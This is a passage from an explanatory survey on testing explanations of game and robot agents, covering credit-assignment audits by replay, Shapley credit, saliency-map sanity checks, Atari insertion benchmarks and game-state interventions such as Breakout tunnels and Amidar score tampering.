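They admit a weakness in the objective. If randomising one step loses 3 points and randomising another gains 3, the total stays the same, so the mask can randomise both. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the objective by assuming that in every state a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. The masked agent then can't outperform the original, so *RICE* drops the absolute value and trains the mask to maximise the game's reward plus a bonus α for every randomised step. Roughly, the mask leaves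 a step alone only if randomising it would lower the reward by more than α.

The assumption is reasonable for most steps of a competent agent, but it fails when the agent makes a move that is worse than a random one. Randomising that step raises the return and also earns the bonus, so the mask will randomise it and the step will get an importance near zero. Yet it may be the most important step in the episode for someone who wants to know why the agent lost.

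RICE's main purpose is to improve agents. It restarts training from a mixture of ordinary starting positions and the critical states the mask identifies, and rewards the agent for exploring from there. In tests on four simulated-robot games and four applications, including driving and network defence, this worked better than restarting from randomly chosen states the agent had visited. The mask evidently finds useful states to train from, but those states don't necessarily reveal why the agent acted as it did there.

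### What random actions can establish

These tests play the changed actions out in the game, so they measure consequences instead of correlations. They also avoid a problem with deleting part of an image, which can create a screen that the game could never show. If random actions at a few steps turn most wins into losses, those wins depended on the agent acting better than randomly at those steps.

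That finding is weaker than it seems, because random actions include absurd ones. Suppose a corridor runs beside a pit for ten steps, and at each step one of the agent's six actions makes it fall in. An agent acting at random survives the corridor with probability (5/6)^10, or about 16%, so the corridor would look critical even though any sensible player gets through it easily. A random choice between "take" and "leave" still picks up the key half the time, so that choice would look less critical than the corridor.

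The absence of an effect is also ambiguous, because the agent's own policy takes over after the random actions and may undo the damage. In a game where the agent could go back for the key, making it leave the key the first time might not lower its reward, even though the agent actually won by picking it up then. Guo and colleagues' test also keeps only the longest unbroken run of important steps, so it can't count both of two decisive moments that are far apart.

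The tests don't show what information the network used. In the original key-and-door game, a network that responds to the picture of the key and one that counts steps would lose the same amount of reward if a random action replaced their choice at the key step.

### An audit by replay

Most recent work on credit concerns language models that act as agents, for example by using software tools or playing text games. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models published between January 2024 and July 2026. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Heady Zhang, 2026) checks three common credit signals against what happened when the agent acted differently.

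The test took place in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks in which the agent learns only at the end whether it succeeded. Zhang collected 50 episodes from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. At each turn, Zhang restored the game, repeated the original action at least three times and let the model play on to the end each time. Zhang then drew four other actions from the model's own policy and played each of those out at least three times. A turn's contribution is

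(success rate after the original action) − (success rate after the alternatives)

This largely avoids the problem of the pit, because the alternatives are actions the model might have chosen. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) adds a safeguard by drawing the alternative without looking at the action being tested. Otherwise the standard of comparison would change with the action, and a bad decision could look good.

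The replays took 20,538 playouts in total. At 13% of turns, the model's choices were so concentrated that Zhang could not draw four valid alternatives. The success rate differed at only 30.5% of the remaining 1,768 turns.

Zhang compared these contributions with three signals:

- scores for each turn from a larger language model acting as a judge;
- the hindsight ratio from *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which depends on how probable the action looks once the outcome is known;
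- the agent's own confidence in its action.

Zhang ranked the turns within each episode by the credit that the judge or the hindsight ratio gave them, ranked them again by contribution, and measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The median was 0.02 for the hindsight ratio and 0.11 for the judge. Both 95% intervals overlapped with the intervals for the same credits shuffled among the turns, so under a rule fixed in advance, both methods counted as no better than chance. The model's confidence did no better, since the 13.1% of turns where it was lowest contained 11.9% of the turns that mattered.

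The rule is rather harsh on the judge, whose scores contained a weak signal. Its interval ran from 0.03 to 0.17, which excludes zero, and it correctly placed 84 of 139 turns above or below the episode's median contribution. But the signal did not help identify the decisive turns, because the turns the judge rated highest were no more likely than the others to have changed the outcome.

The hindsight ratio mostly followed the probability the model had originally given the action, with a median rank correlation of 0.75. After Zhang controlled for that probability, the ratio's correlation with the measured contributions was −0.004. In one episode, the model tried four times in a row to take a cloth from a toilet, even though the first attempt had returned "Nothing happens", and its confidence in the repetitions exceeded 0.9999. An agent stuck in a loop is highly predictable, so a signal that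 follows predictability gives high scores to turns where the agent makes no progress.

The measured contributions are noisy too. Three failures in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, so a measured contribution of zero can hide a large effect. Noise can also make a turn appear to matter when it doesn't, because Zhang counts a turn as mattering whenever the two success rates differ at all. If success were a coin toss from some turn onward whatever the agent did, three replays and twelve alternatives would still give different rates about nine times in ten. Most turns were much less random than that, since all the replays of the original action ended the same way at 86% of them. But the noise still lowers the agreement that even perfect credit could reach with the measured contributions.

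Repeating the audit with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, led to the same conclusion about the hindsight ratio. Zhang also trained agents on the different signals. None reliably beat the untrained model's 42% success rate, but the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 12 percentage points. The audit covers one game and two small models, but the hindsight method's main results came from the same game, so the choice of game was not unfair to the method.

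The usual evidence for a new credit method is still that agents trained with it perform better. In the longest episodes of Crafter, a survival game, agents trained on the explanation-based credit of *Beyond Temporal Proximity* earned about twice the return of agents trained with a rival method. That result doesn't show whether the credited events were the decisive ones, which only replays could settle. *RELACE* (2026), which presents a newer credit method for language-model agents, includes worked examples from ALFWorld, with the caution that they don't establish causal attribution.

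### Skill and luck

Zhang's replays average over everything that might happen after a turn. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, ask what a different action would have done in one episode, given the random events that actually occurred. They replay the episode with some actions replaced by those of a chosen baseline policy. They keep the original random events as long as the replay passes through the same states and actions, and draw new ones where it departs from them. They then divide the resulting loss among the actions using Shapley values, which average an action's effect over every order in which the replacements could be made.

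The main example is a game in which the agent first chooses between two branches. The agent's last action determines whether it gets 1 point or nothing on the skill branch, while a coin toss determines this on the luck branch. An agent that acts at random averages 0.5 points on either branch, so its first action has an advantage of zero.

Suppose this agent takes the skill branch and wins, and the baseline is also random. Replacing only the first action gives an average of 0.75, because half the time the agent ends up with a coin toss. Replacing only the last action gives 0.5, and so does replacing both. Replacing the first action loses 0.25 if we replace it first and 0 if we replace it second, so its average share is 0.125. Replacing the last action loses 0.5 if we replace it first and 0.25 if we replace it second, so its average share is 0.375. The two shares add up to 0.5, the difference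 between the win and the baseline's average.

When the agent avoids the luck branch and then makes the right final move, its first choice earns credit because that move would have been useless on the luck branch. After a win on the luck branch, the last action earns nothing. Li and colleagues report that no other method they tried, including RUDDER, assigned credit correctly in both cases. Better credit didn't always mean faster learning. Their method learned faster than the older ones only when they added noise to the rewards. Without added noise, several older methods did as well or better.

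The credit still depends on the baseline. Li and colleagues show this with a 13-step episode in which an agent collects a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. When the baseline is a random player, almost every step gets about the same credit, because a random player would probably have gone wrong at any of them. When the baseline is a player that can find its way but ignores walls and never uses the key, the steps after the door get almost no credit, and the credit goes to picking up the key, opening the door and some of the moves in the first room.

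Choosing a different baseline offers a way around RUDDER's failure to credit habitual actions. Suppose an agent always takes the key. If the baseline is the agent's own policy, the replacement action is also "take", so taking the key gets no credit. With a baseline that always leaves the key, taking it gets credit for the full 10 points in a winning episode. Li and colleagues used the agent's own policy as the baseline during training, but someone who wants an explanation can choose a baseline without the habit.

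### One win, three answers

Suppose we add a gate between the corridor and the door in the key-and-door game. The gate opens half the time, whatever the agent does, and if it stays shut, the game ends with no reward. The agent that counts steps and ignores the screen takes the key on the second step, finds the gate open and collects 10 points at the door.

The agent's expected return is 0.5 × 8 = 4 at the start. It is still 4 after the agent takes the key, because this agent always takes it, and it rises to 8 when the gate opens. A perfect redistribution therefore assigns 4 points to the gate opening and none to taking the key.

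Replaying the episode with different actions shows that the result depends on the key. Choosing "leave" on the second step reduces the score from 10 points to 0, while nothing the agent does at the gate changes it.

The agent based its decision on a count in the network's memory and did not use the picture of the key. If the key appeared one step later, the agent would walk past it, and no one could have predicted this from the redistribution or the replay.

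## Tests of faithfulness that alter the image or the network

The saliency map that looks right would be unfaithful for the agent that counts steps, so researchers need checks that don't depend on how sensible a map looks. Most of these checks change the network's weights or the image, then compare the result with what we would expect from the map.

### Randomising the weights

A network's behaviour depends on the weights it has learned, so an explanation of that behaviour should change if someone destroys them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test:

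1. Draw the saliency map of an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and draw the map again.
3. Do the same to the layer before it, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original, for example by ranking the pixels in both maps and correlating the rankings.

In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

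They ran these checks on image classifiers. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the layers, failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. An edge detector would outline the key on the step-counting agent's screen whether or not the agent used the key.

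After several rounds of randomisation, a viewer could still make out the bird from the original photograph in the maps produced by integrated gradients and gradient times input. But the signs of the scores had become random, so the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, or by its difference from a baseline, so the image appears in the map whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that visual inspection is a poor way to judge saliency maps.

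Passing the check proves little, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that used the network's weights as the seed for a picture of random dots would pass perfectly, because any change to the weights would produce a new picture.

Failing the check is not conclusive either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) accepts that a good method should respond to the weights, but argues that a method can fail for other reasons. One is the task, since almost any map will highlight the object in a picture that contains only one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. The maps then highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from a random network's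 maps. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check.

### Guided backpropagation in Seaquest

In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro reject the verdict on guided backpropagation, at least for game agents. Their main example is an agent that plays Seaquest by staying at one depth and shooting left or right at whatever appears there. The maps showed strong gradients on a fish at that depth and hardly any on fish elsewhere. Rosynski and colleagues concluded that the agent had memorised a routine, and predicted that it would do badly if the fish began to swim diagonally.

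The map adds information that the agent's score did not provide, because the score was high despite the problem. But the restricted movement was also visible from watching the game, and the researchers did not test the prediction by changing how the fish swim. A fish at another depth may also be harmless for the moment, in which case a flexible player would ignore it too.

The example is some evidence against the concern of Adebayo and colleagues that saliency maps may act like edge detectors, since an edge detector would outline similar fish equally well at any depth. However, a network with random weights might also respond more strongly to some positions than to others, so only a randomisation check on the agent itself could settle the question.

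The maps were more clearly useful for finding programming errors. One agent scored over 3,000 points despite a faulty value branch, so its score did not reveal the fault. Its guided-backpropagation maps were orderly for the advantage branch but strong and chaotic for the value branch, which led the researchers to two mistakes in how they had connected the layers. Finding these mistakes confirmed what the maps suggested, but there was no comparable evidence for the story about the fish.

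### Adding and removing pixels

Insertion and deletion tests check whether the pixels that a map ranks highest drive the network's output. A deletion test removes pixels from the image in order of rank, a few at a time, and runs the network after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall sharply early on, so the area under the curve of output against pixels removed should be small. An insertion test starts from a completely altered image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good ranking should make the output rise early and the area large.

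The two tests can disagree. Suppose a network adds 0.6 to its score for "take" if the key appears in at least one of two places on the screen, and 0.4 if the path to the key is clear. The key appears in both places and the path is clear, so the score is 1. One map ranks the first picture of the key highest, and another ranks the clear path highest. If we restore only the top-ranked feature, the score is 0.6 for the first map and 0.4 for the second, so the first map looks better. If we remove only the top-ranked feature, the score stays at 1 for the first map, because the second picture of the key remains, but falls to 0.6 for the second map, so the second map looks better.

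Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals occur among three widely used measures. They argue that the measures differ because the word "faithful" doesn't specify, for example, which altered inputs to compare or what counts as a good response to them. On this view, insertion is the better measure for finding which pixels are enough to produce an action, and deletion is better for finding which pixels are necessary for it.

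Neither test examines what happens inside the network. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion score shows only that the restored pixels are enough to produce the output along one series of altered images. The network may compute that output differently from how it did on the full image.

### A benchmark on four Atari games

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied both randomisation and insertion to game agents. They trained one agent on each of four games. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders well, but Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man badly. The five saliency methods were:

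- occlusion, which slides a patch of a single colour over the screen and records the change in the chosen action's Q value;
- Greydanus and colleagues' blur method;
- SARFA, which scores changes specific to the chosen action;
- RISE, which covers the screen with many random masks and gives each pixel the average Q value obtained when it was visible;
- LIME, which blanks out random combinations of small segments and fits a simple model to the results.

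In the randomisation check, most methods responded well to changes in the weights. But the blur maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into action values. Replacing the blur with black circles helped little. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all the actions together, largely fixed the problem.

A little algebra suggests why. If a blur changes the features in the layer below by Δh, the value of action a changes by w_a · Δh, where w_a is that action's list of output weights. The blur score adds up the squares of these changes over all n actions. For random weights with mean zero and variance σ², the average result is

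Σ_a (w_a · Δh)² ≈ n σ² |Δh|²

This depends on the size of Δh but not on the particular weights, so the patches that disturb the features most stay bright when the weights are replaced. With only one action, the change depends on whether Δh lines up with that action's weights, so new weights change which patches are bright.

LIME failed on one of the three similarity measures, but probably for a harmless reason. That measure responds to borders, and LIME's maps of any one screen have the same sharp borders whatever the network's weights are, because LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same score.

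For the insertion test, Huber and colleagues started from a fully covered screen and restored 84 of its 7,056 positions at a time. They left out the deletion test because it was too similar to the way the maps are made. They measured two outputs separately. The chosen action's Q value, divided by its value on the original screen, mostly reflects how good the agent's situation is. The advantage, here the chosen action's Q value minus the average Q value over all actions, reflects the choice between actions.

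The table shows the average scores over 1,000 screens per game when black pixels covered the screen. Higher scores are better. The LIME column shows the best of three versions, which slightly favors LIME. The last column shows the scores for restoring pixels in random order.

| Game | Output | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Q value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
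| Ms. Pac-Man | Advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | Q value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Breakout | Advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | Q value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite | Advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | Q value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
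| Space Invaders | Advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The ranking depends on whether the output is the Q value or the advantage. In Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, occlusion ranks first and SARFA fourth for the Q value, but SARFA ranks first for the advantage. In Breakout, SARFA does worse than random order on the Q value, as does occlusion on the advantage. The maps show the same split. In Ms. Pac-Man, the other methods often highlighted the score display, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers looked at did. The score helps to predict how the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move.

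The ranking depends just as much on what covers the screen. When random noise replaced black, random order scored highest for the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders, although its lead was tiny. When Huber and colleagues changed the occlusion patches from black to grey, occlusion's Q-value score in Ms. Pac-Man rose from 0.54 to 2.98 with noise covering the screen and fell from 3.08 to 0.32 with black. Grey patches may score better with noise because the noise averages to mid-grey. SARFA's results also reversed when its patches changed from black to blurred. A high insertion score may therefore show mainly that the saliency method and the test altered the image in similar ways.

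The researchers had also tuned each method on the insertion test itself, trying 4,918 combinations of settings on ten screens. This seems fairer than adjusting the settings until the maps look good, but it makes the insertion scores weaker as independent evidence. The settings mattered a great deal. Widening the black occlusion patches from 2 pixels to 4 reduced the combined score used for tuning from 2.33 to −0.06.

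### Images the network never saw

Most images in an insertion or deletion test fall outside the agent's training distribution. An agent trained on complete game screens has never processed one that is nine-tenths noise, so its output there may not reflect how it plays. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) finds that this distribution shift makes insertion and deletion scores unreliable for image classifiers, often ranking poor maps above better ones.

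The Atari benchmark shows clear signs of the problem. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes valued a completely covered screen more highly than the original. Some of the Q-value scores are also strange, since the curve behind each score ends at 1, when the screen is complete. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, occlusion's score of 5.65 in Frostbite means that the partly covered screens received estimates more than five times as high, on average, as the real one. Such a score is hard to interpret as the agent gradually recovering the information it needs.

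Comparing each method with random order doesn't remove the problem, because the two produce different kinds of unnatural image. Random order leaves isolated dots across the screen, while a good map tends to restore whole objects. The network's output may depend on that difference as well as on the importance of the pixels.

One remedy is to choose a more natural replacement. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, found that filling removed areas with the game's own background worked best for their method, VisionMask. This makes sense in Ms. Pac-Man, where black pixels make an object disappear, but it can still produce a scene that the game could never show. VisionMask trains a second network to select pixels that lead the agent to the same action, while the remaining pixels leave it undecided. It beat five other methods on measures that included insertion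 and deletion. But its training objective is nearly the same as what these tests measure, so its good scores partly show that the training worked.

Another approach is to retrain the network on images with the selected pixels removed, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar. The best-known version is ROAR. If the retrained classifier still performs well, the missing pixels were not essential to the task. But this evaluates a new network, which may have learned to use the remaining pixels even if the original network relied entirely on the missing ones.

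A third option is to accept the limitation and ask a narrower question. Huber and colleagues recommend choosing the alteration according to what someone wants to know. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, SARFA with black patches can show which objects' presence affected the choice of action. This is less ambitious than giving the reason for the action, but its meaning is clear. Repeating the test with several replacements shows how much the answer depends on the choice of replacement. Changing the state of the game and having the emulator draw the new screen avoids many of the unnatural images.

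### Planting a cue

In all of these tests, nobody knows in advance which pixels the network uses. Greydanus and colleagues got around this by giving agents a cue to rely on. They added a row of hint pixels at the top of the screen and, in every frame, brightened the one that stood for the most probable action of a strong "expert" agent. They then trained new agents to copy the expert, whose action these agents could read from the hint pixels. Control agents received the same training, but their hint pixels had random values, so they had to learn from the game itself.

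After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above the human standard, and Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the cue-trained agents from the controls by watching them play. The blur maps clearly distinguished them in all three games, highlighting the hint pixels for the cue-trained agents and parts of the game for the controls. The control agents' maps show that the method did not simply highlight bright pixels at the top of the screen.

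This is good evidence that a blur map can expose a shortcut, but this shortcut was unusually easy to find. The hint was always in the same place, well away from everything else, and was enough by itself to determine the answer, so erasing it should change the action scores a great deal. The features an agent relies on often have weaker effects and are harder to separate from one another.

Suppose erasing the hint would shift an action score by 4 and erasing the ball would shift it by 1. The blur method squares these changes, so the ball appears only a sixteenth as bright as the hint, and a viewer may not notice it. Yet when two actions score within 1 point of each other, the ball can determine which one the agent picks. The cue-trained agents may well have relied on both the hint and the ball, since their maps highlighted both in some Breakout frames.

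An agent may also act for reasons that have no separate location on the screen. It may count steps, respond to the distance between two objects, or use the position of the opponent's paddle in place of the ball's. A method that finds a bright hint pixel could miss all of these, as well as redundant cues.

It is also hard to plant a subtler cue and still know the right answer. Huber and colleagues note that planted features suit image classifiers, where a researcher can edit a dataset and make the label depend on the edit. It is less clear how an agent's long-term decisions should respond to an artificial feature. Greydanus and colleagues avoided this problem by training their agents to imitate an expert instead of learning from rewards. This made the hint the right answer by construction, but the agents learned differently from the ones people usually want to explain.

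### Removing inputs and rerunning the episode

Even a perfect account of one decision may explain little about the result of an episode. For example, a small change to one camera image might push a robot's hand slightly off course and make it miss an object several seconds later.

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) measure these later effects in a vision-language-action model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model has four inputs: a fixed camera, a camera on the robot's wrist, readings of the arm's position, and a written instruction. For each of 30 tasks, Kim and Park divide one successful episode into three to six phases at points where the robot's movements change. Each input in each phase is a "block", so a task with five phases has 20 blocks.

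To test a set of blocks, they replaced those inputs with uninformative averages, or with an empty instruction, and reran the task from the start. During each run, the robot received new camera images that reflected its actions so far, and the run counted as a success or a failure. They estimated each block's Shapley value for success from 128 random orderings of the blocks per task, which for 20 blocks requires 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs.

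They then compared this ranking with four others. "Static" ranks blocks by how much replacing them changes the immediate action, much as a saliency map does. "Leave-one-out" removes one block at a time and reruns the episode. "Phase-restricted" calculates Shapley values within each phase while leaving the other phases intact. The fourth is random.

The deletion test removes the top one to five blocks and measures how much success the robot loses. A higher score is better, unlike in the usual deletion test, where a lower output is better. The insertion test keeps the top one to five blocks, replaces the rest, and measures how much success returns. Each score is the area under the curve as the number of blocks goes from one to five. Brackets show 95% intervals.

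| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 (0.746 to 0.861) | 0.104 (0.050 to 0.163) |
| Phase-restricted | 0.796 (0.743 to 0.846) | 0.082 (0.035 to 0.144) |
| Leave-one-out | 0.780 (0.697 to 0.851) | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035) |
| Static | 0.670 (0.548 to 0.777) | 0.030 (0.002 to 0.062) |
| Random | 0.278 (0.228 to 0.325) | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.009) |

IMPACT-VLA clearly beat the static ranking on both tests, so the inputs that most affect the next movement are not always the ones the task depends on. The static ranking still did far better than random order, which suggests that sensitivity at a single moment is a useful but incomplete guide. Leave-one-out needs far fewer runs than IMPACT-VLA and did about as well on deletion, but it did clearly worse on insertion.

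The insertion scores are low because the robot needs several inputs at once throughout the task. With five phases, keeping five blocks leaves an average of one input per phase. If the robot can grasp an object but then loses all useful input, it still fails. Restoring one essential block therefore rarely makes a run succeed, even though removing one can make it fail. Kim and Park use the insertion scores to compare rankings, not as evidence that any small set of inputs is enough.

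The reruns also showed that inputs at different times can substitute for each other. Among pairs of blocks that appeared to overlap, the later block added an average of 0.025 to the success rate when the earlier one was intact and 0.082, about three times as much, when the earlier one was missing. A map of a single decision can't show this, because earlier events are held fixed when the map is computed.

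The off-distribution objection applies here too, because the robot would not normally see an average camera image. Kim and Park repeated the analysis with grey images, blurred images and noise, and the rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. This is more reassuring than the reversals in the Atari benchmark. But the blocks are much coarser than pixels, so the method can show that the robot needed its wrist camera while reaching for a bowl, but not which part of the image it used.

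The comparison also favors IMPACT-VLA because it ranks blocks by their effect on success under the same replacement that the deletion and insertion tests use, whereas the static ranking doesn't consider success. Every analysis starts from an episode in which the robot succeeded, so the study doesn't show whether the method can explain a failure.

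## Tests that alter the game

Changing the game itself and having it draw the new screen avoids many of the unnatural images that blurring and masking create. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) used such changes to test the conclusions people draw from saliency maps. The researchers first checked how often anyone had tested such conclusions.

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

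A survey covered 90 papers that cited the original work on gradient, blur, object-removal or attention maps for game agents. Eleven of these papers used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in all. Every claim took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain what the agent did. Only 3 of the 46 claims were accompanied by a further experiment.

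The list includes Wang and colleagues' account of their Enduro maps and Greydanus and colleagues' account of the kill shot in Pong. Other claims are bolder. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018) wrote that their Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" when the bright area moved from the cars to the counter showing how many were left to pass. Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016) wrote that a Seaquest agent shot at a diver because it had misunderstood the diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could disprove a claim about "misunderstanding".

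All three experiments supported the claims they tested. Annasamy and Sycara (2019) suspected that their agents had memorised routines. They added a pellet next to a path that Ms. Pac-Man had followed in training, and the agent did not eat it. When they turned a triangle of Space Invaders ships upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2018) suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air, and in further games it died mostly of suffocation.

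Researchers tested their readings for only 3 of the 46 claims, and that rate doesn't measure how often the readings were wrong. The claims also aren't independent, since 17 of them come from Yang and colleagues.

### From a heatmap to a prediction

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form:

{concepts} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}

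In the key-and-door game, a researcher might claim that the key is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise it and will take it wherever it appears. The last part commits the researcher to a prediction. If we move the key and the agent walks past it, the claim is false, even if the key was bright in every saliency map.

Atrey and colleagues test these predictions by changing the game's state, meaning the stored positions, scores and other data it uses to draw each screen. Blurring changes only the picture, and changing some pixels doesn't necessarily change the things the claims are about, such as tunnels and enemies.

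A change to the game state has to suit the claim being tested. Mirroring a Breakout board alters much of the screen but keeps any tunnel intact, so it can test a claim about tunnels. Moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy, so the researcher can't tell which change affected the agent. Atrey and colleagues call a change that alters more than the researcher intended a "fat-hand" intervention.

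The original games' source code isn't available, which makes them hard to edit, so Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) rewrote some of them from scratch in *ToyBox*. Their software can pause a game at any point, export its state and resume from an edited version. The rewritten games look almost the same as the originals but don't reproduce every quirk, so Foley and colleagues trained their agents on the new versions too.

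### The tunnel in Breakout

A Breakout player who clears a column of bricks can send the ball through the gap, where it bounces above the wall and destroys many bricks quickly. Researchers have often claimed that agents aim to do this. In Atrey and colleagues' example, the saliency map was bright around a gap on one side of the wall. The claim to test was that the bricks' salience shows that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore steers the ball toward the gap.

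If the agent recognises tunnels in general, a tunnel should stay about as bright in the saliency map when it moves. The researchers mirrored the bricks alone, then the bricks, ball and paddle together. The same bright pattern did not appear around the tunnel's new position in either case. When they slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel became fainter as it moved left and brighter as it moved right.

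This refutes the claim that the agent has learned about tunnels wherever they are. The map could still be accurate, because the network may treat the two sides differently. Its early layers apply the same filters everywhere on the screen, but the layer after them has a separate weight for each position. Suppose a gap adds 3 to the score for moving toward it when it is on the right, but only 1 when it is on the left. The blur method's formula then gives a saliency of ½ × 3² = 4.5 for erasing the right-hand gap and ½ × 1² = 0.5 for erasing the left-hand one. The map would be nine times brighter on the right, correctly showing that the network responds more strongly to gaps there.

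Foley and colleagues found this kind of lopsided behaviour. For each brick, they removed the rest of its column, so that hitting the brick would complete a tunnel, and measured how long the agent took to hit it. The median time over 30 trials ranged from 17 steps for some bricks to 400 for others. An agent trained for 50 million steps usually sent the ball to the centre column, and one trained for 10 million usually sent it to the right side, whatever the board looked like.

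The same agents did well on a different test, returning balls launched at angles they may never have encountered in training. So altering the game doesn't always make an agent look worse than its score suggests.

Foley and colleagues' agents learned with PPO, and Atrey and colleagues' with A2C (advantage actor-critic), another standard algorithm, so the tunnel test doesn't prove that Atrey and colleagues' agents had the same habit. But it makes the lopsided map believable, because a map that highlighted every tunnel equally would be misleading for an agent that can complete only one.

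In this case, Atrey and colleagues tested whether saliency followed the tunnel but not whether the ball did, although their own template included behaviour. Changing the state always produces a possible screen, but that screen may lie outside the training distribution. An agent that always opens its tunnel on the right, for example, has hardly ever seen one on the left, so its output for a mirrored board could be as arbitrary as its output for a masked screen.

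### The displayed score in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game in which the player must cover all the passages while avoiding enemies. The agent's maps highlighted the player's yellow figure, as expected, but they often highlighted the displayed score just as strongly. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used the score to track its progress through the game. The game is deterministic, so the same score can come up at the same point every time, and the network could have learned which move to make at each score.

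They let the agent play while they altered the display in one of four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps;
- changing it to a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps;
- fixing it at one number between 0 and 200;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down by 1 to 20 at each step.

The paper compared the agent's reward over the first 1,000 steps with the saliency of the display, averaging over 50 samples. The reward fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency followed nearly the same curve as in normal play. The table shows how strongly the change in reward correlated with the change in saliency. The paper gives no gradient result for the first row.

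| Change to the display | Object removal | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated resets to 0 | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| Random numbers | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed number | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Countdown from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

According to the main text, only one of the four object-removal correlations is significant, but in the appendix only one is insignificant and the other three have p-values below 0.001. This discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion. One gets those p-values by treating 1,000 consecutive steps as independent observations, which they aren't, and even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variance. Some of that correlation may also be an artefact, because the researchers set the saliency to zero after the agent died, which ties low saliency to poor results.

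The case shows that similar maps don't imply similar behaviour, but it doesn't refute the map itself. The agent played worse when someone tampered with the score, so it depended on the score, as the map suggested, though the map didn't show how.

Changing the displayed score can change the agent's action without changing the display's brightness in the saliency map. Suppose a display of 120 adds 2 to the network's output for "left", a display of 130 adds 2 to its output for "right", and a blank display adds nothing. Blanking the display changes the network's output by 2 in both cases, so the display is equally bright in both maps. If a researcher shows 130 when the real score is 120, the agent may turn right into an enemy while the display looks the same in the map as before.

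We also can't tell from the reward whether the agent used the score to track its progress through the game. A score of 3,000 at the start of a game is an unusual input, and it might disrupt the network's output even if the agent doesn't use the score as a guide in normal play. A more specific test would be to show the score from a known later point and check whether the agent makes the moves it normally makes there.

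### Enemy distance in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues' third claim came from watching the maps, in which enemies seemed to brighten as they approached the player. If they did, the agent might have been avoiding enemies because it had learned to identify those nearby.

They first recorded each enemy's saliency and distance from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. When they measured saliency by object removal, its correlation with distance was weak and differed in sign from enemy to enemy. They then moved the salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured the saliency again. Distance had almost no effect on saliency, with correlations between −0.063 and 0.039.

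The blur-map results are less clear-cut than the paper's summary, which reports no correlation. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter on the maps when they were closer, with correlations between brightness and distance of −0.19 to −0.32. Moving the enemies removed this pattern for four of the five. The remaining enemy had a correlation of −0.126 (p = 0.01), but across ten tests, covering five enemies and two methods, at least one result like that would occur by chance about one time in ten. The other four enemies had smaller samples, so the test could have missed a weak effect.

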